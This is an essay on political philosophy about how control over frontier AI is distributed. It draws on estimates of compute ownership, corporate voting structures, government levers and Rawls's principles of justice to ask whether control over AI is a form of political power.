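# Who Should Control Advanced AI: The Distribution of Control as a Question of Justice

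## What it means to control an AI system, and to share that control

Control over an AI system is the effective power to decide how to build it, what it will and will not do, who may use it, and when to change it or shut it down. Who should have that power is most pressing for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because only a few developers make them. Much public argument about AI and justice concerns money, including lost jobs, taxes, and who collects the profits. The distribution of control is a separate matter, since a society could share the profits evenly and still leave every decision about the systems to a few people. Philosophers approach it with ideas from two older debates, one about distributive justice (how a society should divide the benefits and burdens of living together) and one about power.

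On 29 October 2026 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT on its free and Go plans. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) reports that the tone became less flattering and answers to a set of health questions became about 12 per cent shorter. The new version also made more factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six of OpenAI's own measures. Plus and Pro subscribers kept their main model. The change may have been good on balance, but the people who received it had no vote on whether less flattery was worth more errors. They could add a note about tone in their settings, as Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* pointed out, or switch to another service.

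*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users of AI companions responded to a personality update with grief. When OpenAI began to merge two modes of ChatGPT in late 2026, one early tester, quoted in TechRadar's *'Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone'*, lost a chatbot personality they had worked to create on a service the company could change at will.

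OpenAI controls ChatGPT, while its users have access, which is permission to use a system on terms that someone else sets. Access can feel like control while it lasts. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and holds that control is always relative to a particular party and a particular level. On that definition, someone who gets a good letter out of ChatGPT is in control of her correspondence but not of ChatGPT, and she may lose control of her correspondence if the terms change.

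### The parts of control

Control over a model is a bundle, and its parts behave differently when people try to share them.

| Part | What its holder can do | How people can share it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute: the chips and data centres that train and run models | Train a model, run it, refuse capacity to others | By dividing it; a chip busy with one job is not free for another |
| Weights: the numbers that make up a trained model | Run or alter the model, given enough compute | By copying, cheaply and for good |
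| Training aims and behaviour rules | Settle what the model is for, what it refuses and whose instructions win | Jointly, for any one model; separate models can have separate rules |
| Terms of access | Set prices, limits and bans | By granting permission to any number of people, who may lose it again |
| Monitoring | See what users do and how the model behaves | By copying; an outside auditor can read the same records |
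| Shutdown | Stop or withdraw the model | By giving several parties a veto, or by requiring their joint consent |
| Public rules | Bind whoever holds the other parts | Only jointly, through legislatures, regulators and courts |

Someone can hold one part of control without the rest. According to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026), customers have been able since 10 November to have GPT-6 Luna, the model in the October episode, process their requests entirely inside India, Japan or Australia. This lets customers choose where the computing happens, but it gives neither them nor the host country the model's weights or a say in how it behaves.

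Weights are the hardest part of an AI system to share only partially. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of ways to share a model, from full public download, through gated access and access over the internet, to models that only a select group of developers may know exist. A developer can in principle choose any of these options, but may not be able to maintain the restrictions. Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers case by case, to prevent misuse, and within about a week someone had leaked them onto a public file-sharing network. Google withheld the code for a technique that clones an artistic style, and one person reproduced it in eleven days.

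Once others have copies of a model's weights, the original developer also loses two other parts of the bundle, the ability to monitor what people do with copies on their own machines and the ability to shut those copies down. Sharing the weights therefore gives more people control of the model and also ends central monitoring and shutdown. Whether losing them is a benefit or a disaster depends on what the model can do and who would otherwise have been able to shut it down.

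A million people can each have their own copy of a model's weights, but if they all use one hosted model, they need a single set of rules for its default behaviour. OpenAI's public rulebook, the Model Spec, lets developers and users customize behaviour within limits set by platform-level rules. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey or disobey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It therefore wants its models to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and then the instructions of the company, developers and users.

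The worry is fair, and the solution only partly addresses it. By ranking whose instructions prevail, OpenAI itself decided whose will counts. The company also has a stake in that decision. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the firm from legal and reputational damage as an aim, alongside helping users and preventing serious harm. There is nothing sinister in a company wanting that, but it writes one party's interest into rules for everybody.

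Public rules take precedence over the other forms of control and bind developers from outside. Tom's Guide reported that Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had concealed features that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable and were designed to keep people, including minors, on the platform. A court can order changes that no user could get by asking. Arizona's citizens therefore have a small, indirect share of control through their attorney general and state law, while users in a country with no comparable law have none.

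### Power to and power over

Political theorists distinguish "power to" from "power over", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces both. "Power to" is an ability, which Thomas Hobbes described in the seventeenth century as a person's present means to obtain some future good. "Power over" is a relation. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Theorists still dispute whether these are one concept or two. Pamela Pansardi argued in *Power to and power over* (2012) that both describe the same category of social facts, since abilities also depend on other people. *A response to Pamela Pansardi* accepts that people are interdependent but denies that this changes the concept, which remains one of ability.

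For AI, the dispute matters less than the fact that a single product can give one party more power to act and another party power over others. Seger and colleagues give the example of someone with little schooling who uses a chatbot to draft a formal complaint. The chatbot increases her power to act. But suppose she asks the same system for a picture of a celebrity and it refuses. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, describes such refusals as removing an option without recourse, and concludes that the developer is using the model to govern its users. He grants that developers also intend to make the models safe.

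For Lazar, how much power over others this gives depends on its degree (how large and robust the effects on a person are), its scope (how much of a person's life it affects) and its concentration (how many people one holder can affect). Power of a low degree can still be harmful. In an evenly divided electorate, a party that could shift each voter by a fraction of one per cent would have a great deal of power over the result, despite having almost none over any individual voter.

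Power over others is not always wrong. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides the team's training and positions with the players' consent and for their good. Nobody would say that the coach disempowers them. The coach differs from a petty tyrant in having the players' consent, a limited remit and some responsiveness to them, and we can ask whether each of these holds for an AI developer. Those who object to unchecked power in itself, even when it is used kindly, call it domination.

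### What people mean by democratizing AI

Companies often present wider access as "democratizing" AI. Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of the word. Democratizing use makes AI systems easier for many people to employ. Democratizing development lets more people help design and build them. Democratizing profits spreads the money made from AI. Democratizing governance spreads influence over decisions about the other three, including whether AI should be used, developed and shared, how, and by whom.

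One of the four can be shared widely while another stays concentrated. For example, a public body might license a single laboratory to run a tool that discovers new drugs but could also be used to find new toxins, and make the resulting medicines available to anyone in need. Use would narrow to one laboratory while the benefits spread. If citizens had voted for that arrangement, governance would have widened too. Similarly, the Windfall Clause, a proposal under which AI firms bind themselves to give away a meaningful part of their profits once these pass a threshold such as one per cent of the world's economic output, could distribute an enormous fortune without changing a signatory's say over its models.

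Even considered on its own, people's use of an AI system can grow in one respect and shrink in another. In August 2026, OpenAI announced unlimited text chats for free users but moved them to its weakest model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*. The users had no part in setting these terms.

Stability AI, which makes image generators, released its Stable Diffusion model for anyone to download and modify, so more people could use and develop it. Its chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, objected to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling the most powerful technology in the world. The company made the decision to release the model itself, and, as Seger and colleagues observe, Mostaque defended a way to spread control without addressing who should make such a large decision. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing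 AI'?*, use a 1950s toy to show that broad access is not enough for democracy. American parents could buy their children an Atomic Energy Lab that contained real uranium, but no one would now call that a triumph of democracy. They argue that spreading the benefits instead raises the same difficulty, because someone must first decide what counts as a social benefit and who receives it.

Both groups conclude that governance is the core of the idea, and Seger and colleagues prefer to call the rest "broad accessibility". This makes the terms clearer, but it puts two different things under one label. A person who chats with a hosted model has access to it, while a person who has downloaded Stable Diffusion to her own computer has the weights, can alter them, and need not worry that someone else will change her copy. She has real control over that one system, but no say in whether it should exist.

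### Control as something to distribute

A good falls under distributive justice when it affects how people's lives go, people have competing claims to it, and institutions they could change determine who gets it. Income meets all three conditions, but rainfall fails the last. Such goods include more than money. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that Aristotle's distributive justice covered honour as well as wealth, and the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin listed power among the "critical social goods" that husbands and wives share unequally. Control over AI also qualifies, since property, company and contract law currently determine who has it, and legislatures can rewrite all three.

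Control is nevertheless an odd good to distribute, because some forms of it cannot increase for everyone at once, as income and many abilities can. *Who's got the power?* (2012), a blog post from the RSA, a British society for the arts, illustrates the difference with a mountain marathon in which any number of runners can finish but only one pair can win. Two parties who can each block the other both have power over others, and both may be safer for it, so the post goes too far in concluding that the amount of such power is fixed. Still, a government could in principle double every citizen's income, but it could not give every citizen the final say on the same model's behaviour rules, since whoever has that say has it over the rest.

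Money is often the wrong remedy for a complaint about control. Young's *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) describes an Ohio city whose main employer announced that it would close its plant. Residents snickered at talk of compensation. They wanted the jobs, but they thought it unjust that a private party had the right to wreck the local economy by its own decision. Lazar gives an example closer to computing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, contact-tracing apps could work well on most phones only through a protocol that Google and Apple designed. The two firms chose a version that protected privacy but could not feed into manual tracing by health authorities. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar objects that the decision was not theirs to make. Paying phone owners a dividend would not have answered that objection.

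The distribution of control is also hard to correct later. A tax office can take half of a fortune at any time if the law allows it. But people who control the AI systems that voters use to look things up and draft arguments could use the small nudges Lazar describes to influence whether a law redistributing that control passes. This argument doesn't assume that any developer has tried to do so. Wealth also buys influence, so the difference is one of degree. A rich person must first spend money to gain influence, while the holder of a widely used model gains it through the product itself. Released weights are also hard to redistribute, because nobody can collect the copies.

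Young would object to talk of sharing control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four of her objections to treating power as something to distribute. First, she argues that power is a relation, not a thing. Second, talk of portions of power focuses on pairs of people and overlooks the institutions around them. Third, it treats an ongoing process as a fixed pattern. Fourth, it presents domination as the concentration of power in a few hands, although in modern industrial societies power can be widely dispersed while people remain tightly constrained. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) describes an opposing view, on which rights, power and even self-respect are simply more goods to distribute.

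Young is right that a society cannot distribute relations themselves, but it can distribute the things that create them: chips, copies of weights, seats on a board, votes, vetoes, and rights to inspect and to appeal. For example, a legislature can change a user's relation to the developer by granting or withholding a right to contest refusals. Young herself counted decision-making power and procedures as matters of justice, and held that justice covers all institutional rules open to collective decision. Her objections work better as warnings about how to share control. A list of who holds which weights on a given day, for instance, leaves out later updates. Her fourth objection counts against assuming that more holders must mean less domination, though it has less force for frontier AI, where there are few holders.

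There are six competing positions on who should hold control, and because control has parts, a person can favour one position for weights and another for behaviour rules. Private control under law leaves decisions with the companies that build the systems, within limits set by public rules. Dispersal would give many separate holders capable systems of their own. Democratic control would settle the main decisions through procedures that give an equal say to the people those decisions govern. Trusteeship would let one party keep control under an enforceable duty to use it for the benefit of others. The common-heritage view would extend to AI a principle of international law under which no state may own certain things and their managers must run them for everyone's benefit. Restriction would limit dangerous capabilities to a few approved holders or users, for safety.

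## Who controls frontier AI now

As of late 2026, a handful of American companies make most of the decisions about the most capable AI models, and they rely on even fewer suppliers. Some of the evidence comes from official records, such as the annual meeting vote totals that listed companies file with a regulator. Other figures are estimates. No public register lists the owners of AI chips, so researchers infer who has them from sales reports, analysts' notes and company disclosures.

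### Who owns the chips

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, which rate each chip by its peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100. Google had the equivalent of about five million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the top American owners.

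Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses "ownership" informally, because outside investors may share the title to a data centre, as they will at Meta's planned Hyperion site. It also attributes rented chips to the company that rents them out. Its figures therefore reflect the owner's power to decide whether to renew a lease, but not the customer's day-to-day control over what the chips do.

Estimates of the gap between countries depend on what researchers count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers 500 large systems and puts about 75 per cent of their performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records, reports that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The 5 per cent figure for Chinese companies is lower partly because it leaves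 out smuggled chips. This omission may be large, since Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Even the top of that range would leave China far behind. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee.

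American companies often build data centres abroad, which puts the machines within reach of a foreign government while executives at headquarters still make the decisions.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that companies rapidly expanded their share of total performance between 2019 and 2025, while the public share, held by governments and universities, shrank. Cost is an obvious reason. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's first Colossus, used 200,000 chips that cost about $7 billion. Newer sites are bigger. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene with 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Roughly one in five of these estimates is off by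 more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong.

### Who builds the models

Some frontier developers own very few chips, and owning chips doesn't make a company a frontier developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers could use in December 2025, regardless of who owned it.

| Developer | Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90 per cent interval |
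|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The evidence for these rows varies in quality. OpenAI has disclosed its own power capacity, so its figure is the most reliable of the larger ones, though it is self-reported. Evidence about Anthropic includes an internal memo written by OpenAI, its competitor. The figures for DeepMind and Meta depend on guesses about how their parent companies divide their chips between AI research and other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show.

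These are the developers with the most compute, but they may not all have the best models. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) does not yet cover the leading Chinese laboratories, some of which compete globally with far fewer chips. Adding China's six leading AI firms to the five in the table gives eleven, a generous count of the developers at or near the frontier. Epoch estimates that the six Chinese firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

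Few organizations build frontier AI, largely because training it has become so expensive. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, cites estimates that Google's Transformer model cost around $900 to train in 2017 and its Gemini Ultra about $190 million in 2023. Universities produced most of the notable models until the mid-2010s, but in 2023 industry released 108 and academia 28. However, careful selection of training data helped a much smaller model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, match xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Those benchmarks are far from a full test of what a model can do, but the result is evidence that the richest developers won't necessarily remain the only ones able to build capable models.

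The use of compute is also less concentrated than its ownership. The medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that about 16 million were running worldwide at the time, which would give the five developers about 38 per cent. Their share rises to about half if new chips take six months to install instead of three. Smaller developers, recommendation systems and people running open-weight models probably account for much of the rest.

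This may not last. In an illustration by Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute, and their share grows by a third each year. It reaches 40 per cent in two and a half years and about 80 per cent within five. Both companies grew faster than the industry in 2025, but one year is weak evidence for a five-year trend, and by the end of the illustration further growth would require enormous new spending on chips.

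### What suppliers can withhold

OpenAI and Anthropic decide how their models behave, but they run them mostly on other companies' machines. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Google also competes with Anthropic through DeepMind. SpaceX is likewise both a supplier and a competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025.

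Companies that rent out AI chips can raise their prices or refuse to expand. Between the start of 2026 and May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent. Sometimes the provider also runs the model. When customers use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI receives part of the revenue but has no operational control over the chips involved. Epoch estimates that counting those chips would add around 25 per cent to OpenAI's total. The large developers now spread their business across several providers. Anthropic added CoreWeave as a supplier in April, and OpenAI has signed with both Amazon and Google. No single provider could easily shut down either developer, but a smaller developer with one contract is in a much weaker position.

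There is less choice further up the supply chain. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of total AI compute, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the remainder through chips they design themselves. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, so a developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's probably still depends on the same manufacturer. Suppliers such as TSMC have no say in what a chatbot refuses to discuss, but they can decide whether and when others get what they need to build and run one.

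### Who decides inside a company

Furendal describes the present system as a private ownership model in which boards, managers and engineers make the major decisions, along with shareholders "in a formal sense". The qualification is there because the owners of a large listed company are usually too scattered to direct it. Some founders have avoided this loss of control with dual-class shares, which give one class of stock more votes than another. (OpenAI and Anthropic have special governance structures of their own, meant to tie them to a public purpose.)

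Furendal suggests that Meta is the most extreme case. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, is chairman and chief executive. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten, and Zuckerberg owns nearly all of them. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists about 2,196 million Class A and 342 million Class B shares in April 2026, so Class B made up 13.5 per cent of the shares but had 60.9 per cent of the votes (3,424 million of 5,620 million). Investors who want to change Meta's voting rules give almost the same figures, 61 per cent of the votes on roughly 13 per cent of the shares, in *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page from PRI, a responsible investment network.

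At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, shareholders voted on a proposal to move to one vote per share. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* sets out the proposal, which recommended phasing out unequal voting over seven years or another period the board could justify. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records 1,313 million votes for and 3,648 million against, or 26 per cent support. Meta does not publish results by class. If all 3,423 million Class B votes at the meeting went against the proposal, as the board recommended, then only 225 million Class A votes opposed it, and about 85 per cent of the Class A votes cast for or against were in favour. On the same assumption, with one vote per share, the proposal would have passed with about 70 per cent.

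Investors at the same meeting wanted a bigger say in the company, but most of them supported the board on AI. On the same assumption about Class B, a proposal for a data-protection assessment of Meta's chatbots won only about 21 per cent of the Class A votes, and one for a report on its use of data for AI won about 33 per cent. Both would have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes, so these results don't support the conclusion that he is preventing ordinary shareholders from tightening control of Meta's AI.

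In Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the board argues that having two share classes lets directors and managers focus on the long term. A founder who cannot be outvoted can delay a profitable product for safety's sake when impatient investors would object, but he can also spend tens of billions on a race they would rather stay out of. The board's defence works only if his judgement is better than theirs. Equal votes per share would hand the decision to large fund managers and still give the people who use the models no vote.

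Zuckerberg's majority also decides who sits on the board, since shareholders elect all twelve directors every year. Stock exchange rules exempt a company with a controlling shareholder from having a mostly independent board, although Meta has chosen to have one. If Class B shares lost their majority of the votes, directors would automatically move to staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Meta acknowledges that this could delay or prevent a change of control. Ordinary shareholders would therefore not gain control of the company quickly if Zuckerberg left.

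Employees have bargaining power because few people can build frontier models. One estimate that Furendal cites implies that salaries made up more than two thirds of the cost of Gemini Ultra. In 2025 Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Such researchers can negotiate what they work on or move to a rival. But their jobs give them no vote, and the shares that Meta pays its staff are Class A. Users have less influence. They can complain or leave, as ChatGPT's free users could when OpenAI changed their model in October. Furendal observes that citizens in general can only react to company decisions or try to limit them from outside.

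### What governments can do

Among the several tools governments have for setting those limits, export control is the one they have used most directly on frontier AI. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In January 2025 it also capped exports to most of the world, but it later withdrew that rule. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and a rule issued the next month allowed officials to license such sales case by case. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, estimates that the rule could permit sales of up to one million chips. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, and Chinese companies owned a little over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If buyers bought the full million, one administrative decision would have nearly doubled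 China's legal stock.

Some chips reach China despite export controls, as the smuggling estimates show, and Chinese firms can also rent compute abroad. The controls also push China to build its own supply. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, although Epoch expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Limited access to foreign memory chips is one of the main constraints on Huawei's production, so controls on components may matter as much as controls on finished chips.

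Through procurement, a government can write conditions about security, testing or permitted uses into its contracts for AI services, and a developer that wants the business has to accept them. The government's bargaining power depends on how much each side needs the other, so a ministry that relies on a single supplier may have to accept the supplier's terms. The state can also fund research directly. Furendal cites the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as evidence that public money can cover costs on the scale of frontier AI development, and suggests prizes for AI systems that the winners would then make freely available.

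A government can use emergency powers without a company's agreement. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, an American president can require firms to put defence orders ahead of other orders. In 2023 the Biden administration issued an order under the same law that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests. Trump revoked it in 2025. States have also nationalised valuable industries before, and Furendal treats nationalisation as the most radical way to bring AI under collective control.

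Licensing means forbidding an activity unless the government permits it. Examples include export licences, building permits for data centres and approvals to connect them to the grid. A state could also require a licence to train or release a frontier model, which would give officials a direct veto over the developer. AI statutes can impose lighter duties without requiring a licence.

These levers are very unequally distributed. The United States has jurisdiction over the five largest owners of compute and most of the machines, and Taiwan has jurisdiction over TSMC. China can direct its own companies and a growing domestic chip industry. Most other governments can regulate what firms sell to their citizens, set terms for their own purchases and control any data centres on their soil, but they cannot control how the models are trained.

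### Where control is most concentrated

Measured by number of holders, control is most concentrated in chip manufacturing, where one company makes almost all the leading chips. One man also holds a majority of the voting power at Meta, and a single developer sets the default behaviour of each hosted model. Ownership of compute is the next most concentrated, followed by the use of compute by frontier developers, who probably still had less than half of the compute at the end of 2025. Access is the most widely spread, with around a billion people using OpenAI's products. Among the parts that give real control, weights are the least concentrated because anyone may download an open-weight model, though these models trail the frontier and the large ones need expensive hardware.

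Mostly different companies top each of these lists, and they depend on one another. Nvidia cannot produce its chips without TSMC, and Anthropic cannot serve its customers without Amazon, Google and SpaceX. This dependence gives each company some check on the others, which a single firm owning the whole chain would not face. It offers less protection against a government, since Nvidia, the five largest owners of compute and the five developers in the table are all American companies, subject to the same president and courts.

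## Why theories of justice rank political power above income

A few American companies control most frontier AI, which is not necessarily unjust. A few people run every country's air traffic control, and passengers seldom feel wronged. To say that someone has a complaint, we need a theory of what people owe one another. The most influential modern theory is that of the American philosopher John Rawls. He put political power and income under separate rules and gave the rule for political power strict priority. If he was right, and if control over AI counts as political power, no amount of money can make up for shutting people out of it.

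### Rawls's two principles

In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) restated the two principles of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*. The first, often called the liberty principle, gives everyone an equal right to a "fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties". Rawls lists these liberties as freedom of thought and conscience, the political liberties (such as voting, standing for office and joining in public debate), freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the protections of the rule of law.

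Rawls's second principle covers social and economic inequalities and has two parts. Fair equality of opportunity requires that people with similar talent and drive have similar prospects of reaching the better positions, whatever class they come from. The difference principle permits the remaining inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the worst off.

The liberty principle comes before both parts of the second principle, and fair equality of opportunity comes before the difference principle. A government may therefore limit a basic liberty only for the sake of other basic liberties, as a chairman limits when each person may speak so that everyone can be heard. It may not take the vote from a group because that group might block policies needed for growth, even if the group itself would become richer. Rawls applies this strict order only to societies with the wealth, institutions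 and habits to make the liberties effective, though they need not be especially rich.

To justify this order, Rawls asks which principles people would choose if they did not know their class, talents, religion or aims. Someone who might belong to a minority faith would not risk her freedom of conscience for a higher income. The case for the political liberties is less direct. They matter mainly because they protect the other liberties and because the political process determines the laws that distribute everything else. Rawls adds that equal standing as a citizen supports self-respect, without which people may not think their plans worth pursuing.

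The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suspected that Rawls had assumed a public-spirited citizen who would never give up politics for material comfort. Rawls admitted that his original argument had gaps, but he denied relying on that ideal and said that politics would be a minor part of most people's lives. His revised argument starts from the idea of citizens as free and equal people who cooperate on fair terms. It will not persuade someone who thinks that any interest can be traded for enough of something else. Rawls considers such a person when he discusses freedom of conscience, and he concedes that the argument has reached "an impasse".

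### The fair value of the political liberties

Two people can have the same right but benefit from it very differently. In *Fair Value of Political Liberty and Ownership of the Means of Production*, Edmundson gives the example of free speech, which is worth more to a woman who owns a newspaper than to one who has no time to read it. For most liberties, Rawls accepts this inequality as long as the difference principle holds. If the state promised to make religious freedom equally useful to everyone, it would have to pay for some believers' cathedrals and distant pilgrimages while giving little to believers with modest needs, which he expected to cause bitter conflict.

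Rawls makes an exception for the political liberties, which must have their "fair value". Citizens who are "similarly gifted and motivated" must have roughly equal chances of influencing government policy and reaching positions of authority, whatever their economic and social class. The guarantee concerns chances, so a citizen who ignores politics has no complaint if she could have had as much influence as others by taking part. A better speaker may also win more support. Edmundson notices a possible loophole, since poverty might itself prevent people from developing political skills or motivation. He therefore takes Rawls to mean that class must not determine who acquires those either.

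Fair value belongs to the liberty principle, so it comes before the difference principle. Rawls had good reason to put it there, because the difference principle sets no limit on the gap between rich and poor. Taken alone, it would allow a policy that gave the poorest person another $100 and the richest another $1 billion, if no alternative did more for the poorest. The richest person could then spend some of that billion on politics.

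Political influence also differs from most of what money buys, such as groceries, because one person's having more of it can leave others with less. If my neighbour dominates public debate, my voice counts for less. Rawls compares the political process to a public facility with limited space, where people with greater means can combine to exclude those with less. Whoever dominates the political process can also rewrite the laws on tax and property, including those meant to keep wealth in check.

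### Two societies with different dividends

Suppose two societies have the same constitution and the same incomes, apart from a yearly payment out of AI profits. Society A pays everyone $30,000, and a single firm sets the rules that the firm's AI systems enforce in lending, welfare claims and public discussion. Society B pays everyone $20,000, and its citizens set those rules together through elected bodies. The $10,000 difference is due to the extra meetings, reviews and delays in Society B.

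| Requirement | What to compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal basic liberties | Legal rights to vote, speak and stand for office | Both societies pass on paper |
| Fair value | Chances of political influence for equally able and motivated citizens | A fails if the firm's rules are political decisions; B passes if its elections are fair |
| Fair equality of opportunity | Chances of reaching powerful posts | Either can pass, depending on how the firm hires and how people reach public office |
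| Difference principle | The position of the worst off | A is ahead on income; B may be ahead on self-respect |

A would be the more just society if only income mattered. But Rawls also counts the social conditions for self-respect among the goods people need, so a supporter of B could argue that living under a firm's rules harms people more than $10,000 helps them. The problem with relying on this argument is that a larger dividend might outweigh the harm.

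Because the order is strict, higher income cannot make up for a loss of political liberty. If A denies its citizens the fair value of their political liberties, it is unjust whether incomes are $30,000 or $300,000. A referendum in favour of the higher income would not make A just, because Rawls holds that a contract to give up a basic liberty has no legal force and that even an overwhelming majority may not vote the basic liberties away.

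If every citizen of B traded her vote for the $10,000 a year she gives up to keep it, the firm would end up with all the control. The trade may still seem worthwhile to each of them, because her vote is only one among millions. Rawls borrows Montesquieu's idea that each citizen's liberty is part of the public's liberty, and so is not hers to sell. The firm in A also sets the rules for public discussion, so it could sway any later vote on the dividend.

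Some of this reasoning does not depend on Rawls. Lazar distinguishes what people use power for, how they use it, and whether they have the authority to use it. A generous dividend is a good use of the firm's power, but it does not show that the firm follows fair procedures or has the authority to decide.

The result would change if the firm in A only chose which films to recommend. Hardly anyone would call that political power, so A would rank higher on the basis of income. The result therefore depends on whether control over AI is a form of political power.

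### Political power or an economic position

Rawls meant his principles for what he called the basic structure, the main institutions that assign people's rights and divide the benefits of living together. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022), a researcher at DeepMind, argues that AI now helps to run that structure. He points to systems that inform decisions about parole, policing, welfare, public housing and loans. He argues that principles of justice apply to these systems because they profoundly affect people's lives and influence whether many separate choices add up over time to inequalities that threaten people's equal standing.

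If Gabriel is right, developers must justify such systems with reasons the public could accept, and a company's private goals are not enough. The systems must also respect basic liberties, promote fair opportunity, and leave the worst off at least as well off as any alternative design would. He argues that a society cannot let companies innovate as they like and then simply redistribute the money, because designers have to prevent some harms, especially to self-respect, when they design the system.

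Most of these standards concern how AI treats people. Under the liberty principle, for instance, Gabriel discusses biased administration and intrusive surveillance. A conscientious monopolist could meet all these standards and still make every decision itself. Gabriel's essay shows that AI can fall under principles of justice, but we need further argument to determine which principle governs control.

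The case for treating control as an economic position goes like this:

1. A person who controls a company's AI systems holds a senior post and directs productive assets.
2. Rawls lists the powers that come with "offices and positions of responsibility" separately from the basic liberties, and his second principle governs how unequal they may be.
3. He also denies that citizens have a basic right to share in controlling the means of production.
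4. Unequal control over AI is therefore just if the posts are open on fair terms and the inequality benefits the worst off.

This case is right about Rawls, but it helps AI companies less than it seems to. Edmundson reports that Rawls also denied that anyone has a basic right to own productive assets privately, so a company facing public control of its models could not object that the government was violating a basic liberty. The first step also groups together very different decisions. The same executive may choose the colour of an app and set the rules for cutting off welfare payments as part of one job.

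The case for treating control as political power looks at the decisions themselves:

1. Political power is the ability to make or shape decisions that bind others, whether or not it comes with public office.
2. When officials rely on an AI system to decide who gets welfare or parole, the results bind people.
3. Whoever sets the system's rules has a large part in those decisions.
4. Fair value requires that equally able and motivated citizens have roughly equal chances of influencing political decisions.
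5. If one company sets the rules and citizens have no comparable way to influence them, the arrangement is unjust.

The argument's weak point is its scope. Rawls defines fair value in terms of government policy and positions of authority. A welfare system fits this definition easily because it carries out government policy. A bank's lending model fits less well, since a rejected customer can try another bank. But if every bank uses the same model, rejection is much more like being subject to a law.

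Gabriel also mentions Rawls's treatment of the media, which suggests a way to apply the liberty principle without treating companies as governments. Rawls did not consider the media part of the basic structure, but he still wanted society to organize them so that the political liberties kept their fair value. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that millions of voters use to learn about candidates, because its owner may be able to make other citizens' political rights worth less, even if the owner's position is purely economic.

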